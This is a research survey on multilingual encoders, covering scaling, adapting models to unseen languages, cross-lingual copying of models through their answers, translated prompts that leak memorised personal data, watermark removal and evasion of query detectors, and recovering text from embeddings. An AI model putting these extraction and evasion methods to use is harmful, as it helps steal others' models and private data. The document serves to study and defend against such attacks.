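L∞ is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited training text. The estimated values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Because φ is positive, extra languages take up capacity and increase the loss. Because ψ is negative, they also reduce the amount of text each language needs, so the languages do help each other. Both effects are small.

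From this they work out that a model needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at the old ones. The text for each language can then shrink by about a third, since 2.74 divided by 4 is 0.69. The computation needed grows about as fast as the number of languages. Adding parameters reduces the penalty from extra languages more effectively than adding text.

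By the same formula, going from one language to 104 would require a network about three times as large. mBERT has a larger vocabulary than BERT, but its layers are no larger. The estimate is rough because the formula comes from other models and assumes that every language supplies the same amount of unrepeated text. That assumption is least realistic for languages like Yoruba, which have much less text than the model could learn from.

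Limited capacity may not be the only reason sharing a model hurts performance. Mueller and colleagues' byte-level tagger averaged 59.5 with a separate model for each of ten languages and 58.9 with one model trained on all of them. Training the joint model further on each language separately raised the average to 61.6. The joint model had learnt something useful from the other languages, but joint training had not found parameters that suited all ten at once. These experiments used labelled task data, and it is uncertain whether the same applies to pre-training.

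### Which cause is responsible?

Transfer to Swedish is good, which could be because Swedish is closely related to English, uses the same alphabet or has a large Wikipedia. Lauscher and colleagues point out that languages closer to English also tend to have more pre-training text. When two features are correlated like this, a regression on a dozen languages can't reliably separate their effects, and it may drop one even when both matter.

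A feature that predicts transfer well may not be what causes it. For XLM-R, the best predictor of question answering is similarity between the sounds of the two languages, with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual scores. It is also the best predictor of name recognition for both XLM-R and mBERT. XLM-R only processes written text, so how a language sounds can hardly be the cause. Languages with similar sounds probably share other things, such as borrowed names or a common region. The contrast between grammar and amount of text is also less clear for XLM-R than for mBERT, since the regression for question answering leaves out the amount of text.

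With so few languages, individual scores can also strongly affect the correlations. XLM-R loses more than 80 points in Chinese and Japanese parsing, far more than mBERT does, possibly because of how its vocabulary handles languages written without spaces. The published scores also probably contain a copying error, because Hindi and Hebrew have identical losses in parsing, tagging and name recognition with both models. It is unclear whether this affected the correlations.

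Experiments that change only one factor are more informative. Rust and colleagues varied the vocabulary and measured performance within a language, while Longpre and colleagues varied the number of languages and measured loss. Only K and colleagues, who varied script, measured transfer of a task from one language to another. The missing experiment would be to pre-train several encoders that differ only in how much Swahili text they receive, then train each on a task in English and test it in Swahili.

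Even a full set of such experiments might not yield a fixed share for each cause. When Deshpande and colleagues tested altered copies of English, changing the script and reversing the word order together reduced transfer by far more than the sum of their separate effects. Transfer may therefore work tolerably for a language with one disadvantage but very badly for a language with two. Swahili shares its alphabet with English, but it has little Wikipedia text, a very different grammar and a poor fit with the model's vocabulary, so fixing any one of these might help little unless the others also improve.

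## Can a model be taught a language that it handles badly or has never seen?

mBERT covers 104 of the more than 6,500 languages that people speak. Sorani Kurdish and Bambara, with millions of speakers each, are among those it leaves out, and Wu and Dredze found it weak in some of the languages it includes. Researchers can usually improve matters if they have raw text in the language. They have five main methods.

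| Method | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| More text | Developers pre-train a new model on a larger collection | Several hundred megabytes of text per language, and the budget for full pre-training |
| Continued pre-training | An existing model gets further gap-filling training in the new language | Some raw text and modest computing power |
| Extended vocabulary | The model gets new word pieces, each with its own vector | Raw text to choose the pieces and train their vectors |
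| Adapters | Small extra layers learn the language while the rest of the model stays fixed | Raw text, and a separate set of layers for each language |
| Late addition | Developers add the language near the end of pre-training | Raw text, and control of the pre-training run |

### More text from the web

To train XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using one snapshot for English and twelve for every other language. This increased the Mongolian text from 6 million tokens to 248 million, or about 3,000 megabytes. The team found that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes. Even the web didn't supply enough text for Scottish Gaelic, Oromo and Assamese, which had only about 100 megabytes each.

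Conneau and colleagues also pre-trained two models of the same size on the same seven languages, one on Wikipedia and the other on web text, then trained both on inference in English. With web text, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.7% in English, from 62.3% to 66.9% in Urdu, and from 60.8% to 71.2% in Swahili. The gap between English and Swahili shrank from 21.5 points to 14.5, but the gap between English and Urdu shrank only from 20.0 to 18.8. This is close to the missing experiment on Swahili text, but it changed both the kind and the amount of text for all seven languages at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra Swahili text.

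### Continued pre-training

Most researchers can't afford to train another XLM-R, but they can continue an existing model's gap-filling pre-training on text in the new language. In *When Being Unseen from mBERT is just the Beginning*, Muller, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) tried this with 15 languages absent from mBERT's pre-training data. They fine-tuned mBERT on labelled sentences in each language, with and without the continued pre-training, and compared it with older networks that use fixed word vectors.

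They called a language easy if mBERT beat this baseline without continued pre-training, intermediate if mBERT needed continued pre-training to beat it, and hard if mBERT fell short even with continued pre-training. In the parsing scores below, a prediction counts as correct only if both the word and the relation are correct.

| Language | Task | Baseline | mBERT | After continued pre-training | Group |
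|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese | Parsing | 83.1 | 84.0 | 86.4 | Easy |
| Swiss German | Parsing | 32.2 | 41.2 | 69.6 | Easy |
| Maltese | Parsing | 79.7 | 74.4 | 82.1 | Intermediate |
| Wolof | Parsing | 77.0 | 73.3 | 77.9 | Intermediate |
| Uyghur | Parsing | 67.9 | 45.5 | 48.9 | Hard |
| Sorani Kurdish | Names | 80.5 | 70.4 | 75.6 | Hard |

"Easy" only means better than the baseline. mBERT scored a poor 41.2 in Swiss German, partly because it had only 100 labelled sentences to train on, and continued pre-training added 28 points. Continued pre-training can help even with very little text. In Bambara, 1,000 sentences raised tagging accuracy from 90.2% to 92.6%.

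All these scores come from models trained on labelled data in the target language. They show that mBERT can learn to represent Maltese better, but they don't measure how much this improves transfer from English. Continued pre-training can also overwrite what a model knows about its other languages. If it weakens the match between the model's English and Maltese representations, transfer from English could improve less than these scores suggest.

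Other researchers have had similar success with XLM-R. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast*, a 2026 paper on a corpus for Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, cites an experiment by Ebrahimi and Kann (2021) that used only text from the New Testament. The method improved tagging by 17.7% and name recognition by 6.3 F1 points, and beat more complex methods when text was scarce.

### Why Uyghur is hard

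Each of the easy languages is closely related to a language in mBERT's pre-training data and uses the same script. Uyghur is related to Turkish, which mBERT handles well, but it uses Arabic script instead of Turkish's Latin letters. Muller and colleagues suspected that this difference kept mBERT from applying what it had learned from Turkish to Uyghur. They wrote rules that replace each Uyghur letter with the usual Turkish spelling of its sound, and repeated the training on the converted text.

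After continued pre-training, the parsing score was 66.8 on converted text and 48.9 on the original. Name recognition rose from 34.7 to 55.2 in Uyghur and from 75.6 to 82.7 in Sorani Kurdish, putting both above their baselines. Conversion also raised the Uyghur tagging score to 89.8. The size of that gain is unclear because the paper gives two different scores for the original text, 88.4 and 77.3, which imply gains of 1.4 and 12.5 points.

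Using the script of a related language that mBERT knows well seems to help, but Latin letters have no special advantage. Mingrelian shares a script with Georgian, a related language, and converting it to Latin letters lowered its name recognition score from 68.4 to 62.6. Converting Arabic, which mBERT already knows in its own script, lowered the score by 6.9 points. The evidence is uneven, though. Conversion slightly lowered the scores for Erzya and Buryat, for which the researchers used a standard Russian conversion tool instead of rules tailored to a related language.

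These results can be reconciled with those of K and colleagues, who gave English an invented script and found almost no loss in performance. Their models had plenty of pre-training text in that script, whereas a model has none in an unseen language and so depends much more on what it can reuse from related languages.

### New entries in the vocabulary

Writing conversion rules requires knowledge of both languages. Another option is to give the model word pieces that suit the new language. A simple way to do this is to add 99 frequent pieces to mBERT's vocabulary before continued pre-training. Muller and colleagues report that this improved Maltese parsing by another 0.8 points.

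Some scripts require new vocabulary entries. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested XLM-R on N'ko, Ol Chiki, Tifinagh and Tibetan, whose characters are mostly missing from its vocabulary. The tokenizer replaces the missing characters with a single "unknown" marker, and XLM-R scored close to random. Models that process individual characters or images of text avoid this problem and did better on these scripts, although XLM-R still had the best overall averages.

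In *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models*, Kumar and Dušek (2026) replaced mBERT's whole vocabulary with 30,000 pieces for Scottish Gaelic, a language that mBERT's pre-training did not include. Each new piece's vector started as the average of the vectors for the old pieces it replaced. They then continued pre-training on 250,000 Gaelic examples and fine-tuned on labelled Gaelic. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last row is for a network with mBERT's architecture that started from random parameters.

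| Starting model | Names, old vocabulary | Names, Gaelic vocabulary | Tagging, old vocabulary | Tagging, Gaelic vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 84.0 | 84.7 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| mBERT | 83.9 | 85.3 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| mmBERT | 63.4 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 97.1 |
| Random parameters | 82.3 | 82.1 | 96.5 | 96.1 |

The Gaelic vocabulary makes little difference to mBERT but a large one to mmBERT, the 2025 encoder by Marone and colleagues. mBERT is only about one to three points better than the network that started from random parameters, and no better than English BERT with the old vocabulary. With this much Gaelic text, pretraining on a hundred other languages seems to add little on these two tasks. The name test has only 100 sentences, so differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

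Kumar and Dušek report much larger gains in predicting missing pieces of text. mBERT predicted 28.3% of them correctly after ordinary continued pre-training with its own vocabulary, and about 55% with the Gaelic vocabulary and fixed word vectors. But the two vocabularies split the text into different pieces, so the models were tested on different predictions, and some of the gain may come from an easier test.

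Adding new pieces to a model's vocabulary can even do harm. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports that two generative models, after further training on Nepali, both predicted Nepali text best without any new pieces. Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* that new pieces get fewer training steps than the original vocabulary had, which may be one reason for this result.

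### Adapters

Adapters are small layers inserted between a model's existing ones. An adapter might compress each vector from 768 numbers to 48, expand it to 768 again and add the result to the original vector. Twelve of these, one for each layer of mBERT, would have about 0.9 million weights, or 0.5% of the model's parameters. Training leaves the original parameters unchanged, so teaching the model Faroese can't damage its Spanish.

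Pfeiffer and colleagues proposed in 2020 to train one set of adapters on raw text in English and another on raw text in the target language. With the English adapters in place, researchers then train a task adapter on labelled English data. To use the model in the target language, they replace the English adapters with those for the target language and keep the task adapter. Artetxe and colleagues similarly swapped English word vectors for Hindi ones.

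Adapters save storage and protect the other languages, but it is less clear that they improve scores. Muller and colleagues write that adapters bring no significant improvement over plain continued pre-training when labelled data in the target language is available. The paper on the Vietnamese corpus cites a more favourable 2025 result, in which adapters matched or beat full fine-tuning of mBERT and XLM-R on name recognition and sentiment analysis.

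### How mmBERT added 1,723 languages

Marone and colleagues released mmBERT in September 2025. They added languages in three stages and reduced the share of hidden word pieces at each stage.

| Stage | Training tokens | Languages | Sampling exponent | Pieces hidden | English share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 | 30% | 35% |
| Middle stage | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 | 15% | 12% |
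| Final stage | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 | 5% | 10% |

As in mBERT, a lower exponent gives small languages a larger share of the training data. If one language has 1,000 times as much web text as another, the model trains on about 126 times as much text from the larger one with an exponent of 0.7, 32 times as much with 0.5, and 8 times as much with 0.3.

The smallest languages are added last because they have so little text. If they had been included from the start, the model would have gone through the same pages many times, and repeated text quickly loses its value, as Longpre and colleagues' formula describes. Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid more than about five passes. They also expected the model to learn a late language quickly if it had already been trained on a related one, such as Icelandic before Faroese.

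In the final stage, the learning rate falls to 2% of its peak. Marone and colleagues ran this stage three times from the same point, once with extra English, once with the 110 languages of the middle stage, and once with all 1,833. For the base model, they then merged the parameters of the three versions into one.

This gave them a fair test of what the new languages contributed. They fine-tuned the versions on English question answering and tested them in Tigrinya and Faroese, which only the 1,833-language version had seen. Its F1 was 12.1 points higher than the 110-language version's in Tigrinya and 15.4 points higher in Faroese. They also report these gains as 68% and 26%, which implies that F1 rose from about 18 to 30 in Tigrinya and from about 59 to 75 in Faroese. Despite the large relative gain in Tigrinya, the model still answers most questions in that language badly.

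The test shows that a language can gain a lot from a small share of the data in the last 3% of training. Marone and colleagues did not train a version with all 1,833 languages from the beginning, so we can't tell from this test whether adding a language late is better than adding it early.

### Two languages out of 1,723

Tigrinya and Faroese are the only late additions tested, because few of these languages have good test data. Faroese is an especially favourable case because it is closely related to Icelandic, uses the same alphabet and has a fair amount of text online. *Transfer to a Low-Resource Language via Close Relatives* (2023) collected 9 million words from Faroese websites. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes Luxembourgish, which has similar advantages, as a practical upper bound on what transfer can achieve for low-resource languages.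 Most of the other 1,721 languages probably gained less than Faroese, and some may have gained nothing.

*Taxi1500* (2023), a text classification dataset in 1,500 languages, makes wider tests possible. But it consists of Bible verses, and much of the web text in the smallest languages also comes from the Bible, so a model might already have seen the test sentences.

Marone and colleagues also report that mmBERT beats two large generative models on a Faroese test. It leads Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 69.8, by 6 points and OpenAI's o3, which scored 67.7, by 8.3, so mmBERT scored about 76. But *FoQA* (2025), which introduced the test, reports 77.6 for the older GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4-turbo may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions, but its score still makes it hard to claim that mmBERT is better at Faroese than large generative models in general.

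Newer models have also replaced both models in the comparison. On a leaderboard for African languages run by UBC NLP, a University of British Columbia research group, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro scores 55.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 51.9. These scores don't measure performance on Faroese, but a comparison with current models could easily turn out differently.

### Other researchers' tests of mmBERT

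Marone and colleagues report an average score of 72.8 for mmBERT base on XTREME without its retrieval tasks, against 70.4 for the smaller XLM-R. mmBERT base scores higher on inference, paraphrases, commonsense reasoning and question answering, but not on name recognition or tagging.

Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (2026), in *MrBERT*, ran both models themselves and found nearly the same lead, with mmBERT scoring 77.8 and XLM-R 75.4. They chose learning rates on validation data, so the lead doesn't depend on Marone and colleagues' more generous way of choosing settings. mmBERT again trailed XLM-R in tagging, by 1.2 points, but matched it in name recognition. The test covered only languages used to pre-train their own encoder, MrBERT, which averaged 76.2.

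*ModernELECTRA* (2026) compared the small version of mmBERT with Multilingual MiniLM, a compressed relative of XLM-R. mmBERT scored higher on average, 68.1 to 66.4, but was 3.2 points behind in name recognition and 8.3 behind in tagging. Marone and colleagues blame mmBERT's tokenizer for such scores, and the Gaelic results suggest they are right about tagging. A new vocabulary raised mmBERT's Gaelic tagging score from 89.6% to 97.1%, level with mBERT. Name recognition also improved but stayed almost eight points behind mBERT, so the tokenizer may not be the only problem.

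The new encoders of 2026 don't try to match mmBERT's coverage. MrBERT has 35 languages, and the multilingual model in *ModernELECTRA* has 46.

### Has the gap between languages narrowed?

The gap narrowed a good deal between mBERT and XLM-R but hardly at all between XLM-R and mmBERT, at least for languages that all three cover. The table shows accuracy on XNLI after training in English. The averages and gaps are calculated from the scores that Conneau and colleagues and Marone and colleagues report for Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

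| Model | English | Average of nine other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (2018) | 82.1 | 68.2 | 13.9 |
| XLM-R, smaller version (2019) | 85.8 | 76.8 | 9.0 |
| mmBERT base (2025) | 85.9 | 76.8 | 9.1 |

XLM-R narrowed the gap with English most for the languages that mBERT handled worst. The gap between English and Swahili fell from 31.7 points to 19.3, while the gap between English and Spanish fell from 7.8 to 5.1.

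By these figures, mmBERT is no better at inference than XLM-R was six years earlier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to mmBERT because the scores come from different laboratories. When Marone and colleagues tested both models, XLM-R averaged 74.6% on XNLI, below the 76.2% that Conneau and colleagues had reported, and mmBERT averaged 77.1%. On a separate English inference test, mmBERT beat XLM-R by 2.7 points, close to its 2.5-point lead on XNLI. English and the other languages therefore improved by similar amounts in these tests, which would leave the gap between them about the same.

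Languages outside a model's pre-training data remain far behind those included in it. *Zero-shot Dependency Parsing with Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Bootstrapping* (2026) tested parsers on 28 languages for which they had no labelled data. One parser, built on a compressed mBERT, averaged 59.3 on languages in mBERT's pre-training data and 39.3 on the others. Among the included languages, the average was 50.1 for those with up to 50 MB of pre-training text and 67.7 for those with more than 200 MB. The study's new training method changed the score for languages outside the pre-training data by only one or two points.

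Large generative models haven't closed the gap either. *Left Behind* (2026) compared 2,000 of their answers and found that the models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English. The only model in the study that was designed specifically to cover many languages did worst, because it answered in a related language instead of the one in the prompt.

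## What happens when an English-only model is copied into a multilingual one?

The copy works in languages the original was never built for, and it does best in those its new encoder already handles best. The main evidence is a 2020 experiment with an English inference classifier. Copying lowered the new model's score by 12.1 to 14.5 percentage points in each of 15 languages, so the gaps between English and the weaker languages stayed about the same.

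### Copying a classifier through its answers

That experiment extends *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), in which Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied a victim model, a fine-tuned BERT. They sent it as many queries as its training data had examples, then fine-tuned a second BERT on the answers.

Many of the queries were random words from Wikipedia. On MNLI, the English collection that supplies the training data for XNLI, the victim labelled 85.8% of pairs correctly. A copy trained on random words scored 76.3%, and one trained on queries built from real Wikipedia sentences scored 77.8%. With random words, the copy lost 3.0 points in sentiment classification and 11.5 F1 points in question answering. The MNLI attack would have cost about $390 at the prices of similar Google services.

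A model can learn from nonsense inputs because the victim labels any input, and enough labels reveal roughly where the victim's boundary between "entailment" and "contradiction" lies. This only works well if the copy has already been pre-trained on the language. Krishna and colleagues also trained a small question answering network with ready-made word vectors but without BERT's pre-training. It reached an F1 of 79.5 when trained on the victim's answers to real questions, but only 55.9 when trained on its answers to random ones.

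The attacker's encoder also mattered more than the victim's. With queries built from Wikipedia sentences, a large BERT that copied a small one scored 76.3%, while a small BERT that copied a large one scored 72.5%. If the copy learns the task from the victim but gets its knowledge of language from its own encoder, a copy whose encoder was pretrained on a hundred languages might be able to perform the stolen task in all of them.

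### From English into 15 languages

*The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2020) tested this by copying a victim model, RoBERTa-Large, into the larger version of XLM-R. The victim was an English encoder similar to BERT, fine-tuned for inference on MNLI. The copy learned from about 392,000 pairs made of random English words, for which the victim returned only a label. Its training data therefore contained no real examples of the task in any language, and no labels for text in languages other than English.

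The table compares the copy's XNLI accuracy with that of the same encoder trained on real English data, for eight of the 15 languages. The last column corrects for random guessing, which would score 33.3%. The loss and the share kept are calculated from the published scores.

| Language | Trained on real English data | Copy | Loss | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 77.0 | 12.1 | 78% |
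| Spanish | 85.1 | 71.8 | 13.3 | 74% |
| Greek | 82.9 | 68.4 | 14.5 | 71% |
| Chinese | 80.2 | 67.6 | 12.6 | 73% |
| Turkish | 79.6 | 67.4 | 12.2 | 74% |
| Hindi | 76.9 | 64.2 | 12.7 | 71% |
| Swahili | 73.9 | 60.9 | 13.0 | 68% |
| Urdu | 73.8 | 60.3 | 13.5 | 67% |

XLM-R trained on real English data scores 15.2 points lower in Swahili than in English, and the copy scores 16.1 points lower, so copying widened the gap by only 0.9 points. Averaged over the 14 languages other than English, the gap grew from 8.8 points to 9.6.

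The two sets of scores correlate at 0.99 across the 15 languages, and above 0.98 without English. Both models were tested on the same sentences, so part of this may reflect translations that are harder in some languages than in others. But the victim only labelled English words, so it can hardly be the source of the differences between languages, which come almost wholly from XLM-R.

The choice of encoder can matter more than whether the training data is real. The copied XLM-R, trained on nonsense, beats mBERT trained on real English pairs by 4 points in Hindi and more than 10 in Swahili. But it is 5 points worse than mBERT in English, and XLM-R is also the larger network.

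Even when the loss in points is similar, the copy loses a larger share of the accuracy above chance in languages where the original model was less accurate. It keeps (77.0 − 33.3) / (89.1 − 33.3), or 78%, of that accuracy in English, but (60.3 − 33.3) / (73.8 − 33.3), or 67%, in Urdu.

Keskar and colleagues describe the copy as better than an older network from the XNLI paper, which is true in 14 languages, but in Greek the copy is half a point worse. They also write that the copy generalises to other languages far better than the victim, RoBERTa. They don't give RoBERTa's scores in those languages, but they are very probably right, because RoBERTa learned from English text.

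### Why did the copy lose 12 points even in English?

An XLM-R copy of the English-only victim scores 12 points lower than the victim on MNLI's development set, and about half of that loss seems to come from the change of encoder. The victim, a RoBERTa-Large model, scores 90.6%. A RoBERTa-Large copy scores 84.3%, and the XLM-R copy scores 78.6%, 5.7 points lower. Keskar and colleagues say that using the multilingual model does not appreciably reduce performance, which understates this difference.

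With real training data, XLM-R is only about 1.5 points behind RoBERTa in English, judging by two slightly different tests. So the multilingual encoder was at a much greater disadvantage when it had to learn from random words. The experiment doesn't explain why. An attacker who wants only an English classifier would do better with an English encoder, because covering the other 14 languages means losing roughly those 6 points in English.

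### A little real English data

After the copying stage, Keskar and colleagues fine-tuned the copy on some of the victim's real training examples. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Real English pairs | English | Spanish | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 60.3 |
| 1% (about 3,900) | 82.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| 5% (about 19,600) | 86.2 | 81.3 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
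| 10% (about 39,300) | 87.4 | 82.5 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| All, without copying | 89.1 | 85.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 |

Even 1% of the real data helps every language. With 5%, the copy matches or beats the smaller XLM-R trained on all of it in 12 of the 15 languages and is within half a point in the other three. Mixing the real pairs with the random ones from the start works less well in every language.

English benefits more than Swahili, though. Real pairs amounting to 10% of the training set recover 86% of what English lost through copying, but only 68% of what Swahili lost, and the gap between the two languages grows to 17.7 points. English data helps most with the English part of the task. Further training on English might also have made the model forget some of its Swahili, as Keung and colleagues suspected with mBERT.

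It is hard to tell how much the stolen answers contributed to these scores, because the experiment lacks a model trained only on the 1%, 5% or 10% of real pairs. Krishna and colleagues found that a BERT trained on a tenth of the real data scored 81.9% in English, well above the 76.3% of a copy trained on ten times as many random pairs. Someone with 39,000 real labelled pairs might therefore gain little from copying. A real attacker would also rarely have part of the victim's own training data.

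### How far does the result reach?

The direct evidence that a stolen skill transfers comes from one task and one family of encoders. The paper mentions mBERT as a possible starting point but has no results for it. If copying lowered mBERT's Swahili accuracy by 13 points, it would fall from 50.4% to about 37%, barely better than guessing. If mBERT instead kept two thirds of its margin over guessing, as XLM-R did, it would score about 45%. Both assumptions fit the XLM-R scores fairly well, so those scores can't show which is more accurate for a weaker encoder.

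Inference may also be a favourable task for copying. Parsers and taggers lose far more than inference classifiers when transferred from English to distant languages, even with real training data, and Keskar and colleagues did not try copying a parser or a tagger. Swahili is the only XNLI language with a very small Wikipedia, so the results don't show what would happen in Yoruba, let alone in a language missing from the encoder's pre-training.

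Changing the subject matter of the random words reduced the copy's accuracy more than changing the language did. When the words came from papers on COVID-19 instead of Wikipedia, accuracy on MNLI fell from 78.6% to chance. Frequent words in the medical collection included "influenza" and "respiratory", while those in the Wikipedia collection included "television" and "government". Random queries apparently have to resemble the victim's usual subject matter, which an attacker may not know.

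Keskar and colleagues suggest that random queries work because pre-trained models can't distinguish them from real text. They found that 1,000 real examples and 1,000 random ones lay at similar distances from the real training data. But two sets can lie at similar distances and still be distinguishable. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier on the victim's internal vectors and output scores, and it separated real inference pairs from random ones with 99.1% accuracy.

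### Evidence from generative models

Most newer research on model extraction is about models that write text, and little of it reports results by language. One exception is *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024), which copied the translation ability of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo into the smaller Llama3-8B. The table shows BLEU-4 scores, which measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, from 0 to 1.

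| Translation into English from | Victim | Llama3-8B before copying | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.308 |
| Czech | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.249 |
| Finnish | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.196 |

The copy reached between 78% and 82% of the victim's score in each language. But it used only 16 queries per language, far too few to teach a model Finnish. Llama3-8B must already have been able to translate, and the queries probably mainly taught it what kind of answer to give. The researchers also queried the victim separately for each language pair, so the experiment doesn't test whether a skill copied through English queries transfers to Finnish.

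Distillation, a legitimate kind of copying in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers, is a closer parallel. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested s1, a multilingual Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 1,000 English answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on 250 school mathematics problems in each language. The last column is for another Qwen model of the same size, trained with 800,000 English and Chinese answers.

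| Language | Qwen2.5 | s1 (1,000 answers) | R1-Distill-Qwen (800,000 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.0 | 92.8 | 83.6 |
| Chinese | 84.0 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Telugu | 50.8 | 59.6 | 22.4 |
| Swahili | 40.4 | 55.6 | 22.4 |

Training Qwen on English answers produced s1, which scored higher than Qwen in all 11 languages tested but remained weak in the languages where Qwen was weak. The scores before and after training have a correlation of 0.95, though Swahili and Telugu account for most of it. The result resembles the one with XLM-R, although the task and the kind of model are different.

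The low Swahili and Telugu scores in the last column suggest a drawback that didn't appear in the XLM-R experiment. The study attributes them to catastrophic forgetting during the much longer training on English and Chinese. This explanation is unproven because the two distilled models differ in more than the number of answers. If it is right, an attacker who collects more English answers could end up with a copy that works in fewer languages.

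A more capable model isn't necessarily a better teacher in other languages either. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) trained students on text that ten models had written in six languages. Neither a teacher's size nor its average score on multilingual benchmarks significantly predicted how well it taught. This fits the finding by Krishna and colleagues that the copy's starting model matters more than the victim, although here the difference between teachers lay in the quality and variety of their text.

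A related attack recovers personal data that a model has memorised. Xompero and Zanzotto (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, translated English prompts that made models leak such data. Some still worked in other languages, and a larger share worked on models with greater multilingual ability. The share dropped sharply when the original wording was lost, even if the prompt stayed in English. Memorised text is tied to particular words, unlike a skill such as inference.

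Companies also report attempts to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Google's Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the language of the question. Google infers from the range of questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. If so, they tried to collect answers in the languages they needed instead of relying on transfer from English. Google says it detected the campaign in real time, but doesn't name the languages or report how well any resulting copy worked.

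### Would a watermark reveal the copy?

Keskar and colleagues claim that multilingual copying would make watermarks useless, but they didn't test this. A watermark here is a set of deliberately wrong answers that the victim model's owner returns for a tiny fraction of queries and records. A copy trained on these answers may memorise them, so the owner can later send the same queries to a suspected copy and check whether it makes the same mistakes.

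Krishna and colleagues had tested such a watermark on English copies by giving wrong answers to 0.1% of the inference queries, or about 390. The copy repeated 52.8% of these wrong answers after three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten. A copy made without the watermark gave the same answers only 2.8% of the time. The watermark could therefore identify a copy, but it lowered the three-pass copy's accuracy by only half a point. It also fails if the thief keeps the copy private, and further training can remove it.

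Moving the copy to another language doesn't obviously defeat this check. The XLM-R copy still accepts English, its best language, so an owner who can send it English text could use the original list. The claim is more plausible for a service that only accepts Hindi, because the owner would have to translate the queries, and the memorised mistakes might not carry over. For random words, it isn't clear what a correct translation would be.

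Generative models need a different kind of watermark. In one common design, a secret key and the last few word pieces determine a list of favoured pieces, and the model chooses slightly more often from that list. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that a model trained on such text picks up traces of the preference. When 5% of the training text was watermarked and they could inspect the trained model's predictions, they found a signal so strong that it would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 cases.

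These traces appear only after sequences of pieces that occurred in the watermarked text. A model that learned from watermarked English would rarely produce those sequences when writing Hindi, so its Hindi output should carry little of the signal. The owner's best chance would again be to test the model in English.

Later results for generative models are less encouraging, even within one language. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found two ways to remove an inherited watermark completely, one of which also preserved what the student model had learned. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested three watermarks against several methods of copying and found that they often did not survive in the copy, with one frequently leaving no trace.

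Liu and colleagues also tested translating the watermarked answers into French and back into English before training the copies on them. This weakened the one watermark that the copies had clearly inherited, but it also made the copies worse. With that watermark, the copy's average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 48.6%, and its answers resembled the victim's much less. The researchers leave wider language coverage to future work.

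Research on watermarks in several languages mostly examines the text itself, not models trained on it, according to the review in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026). *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) found that translation could reduce detection to chance. Watermarks can also be weaker in some languages even without translation. In a test of five languages in *TextSeal* (2026), detection worked best in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Japanese, at 51%. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) reports that a strong watermark distorts a text's meaning more in Spanish, French and Russian than in English, though its measure of meaning may be less accurate outside English.

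Defences that inspect queries are unaffected by the attacker's choice of encoder, because the victim receives English text either way. The classifier that recognised random word pairs with 99.1% accuracy would work equally well against an attacker using a multilingual model, but the attacker can evade it by sending ordinary sentences. Liu and colleagues found that two detectors recognised an attack that generates its own distinctive questions, but could hardly distinguish normal use from an attack that draws on a fixed pool of existing questions.

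## Can an attack trained on English recover text in other languages from embeddings?

An attack trained on English can recover part of the text in other languages, at least West European ones. Against vectors from mBERT, the attack scores 21.3 out of 100 for overlap with the original wording when the hidden text is English, 11.7 when it is French and 4.5 when it is German. Some of the drop is due to the scoring, because the attack sometimes reconstructs a French sentence in English, which overlaps little with the original wording. The main tests of English-trained attacks cover only languages written in Latin letters.

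### Why a vector can give away its text

An embedding has far more bits than it needs to store the text it came from. A passage of 32 word pieces from mBERT's vocabulary fits into about 540 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers has 24,576. Training does not force an encoder to discard the wording, and a vector that can identify one document among millions has to keep much of the content.

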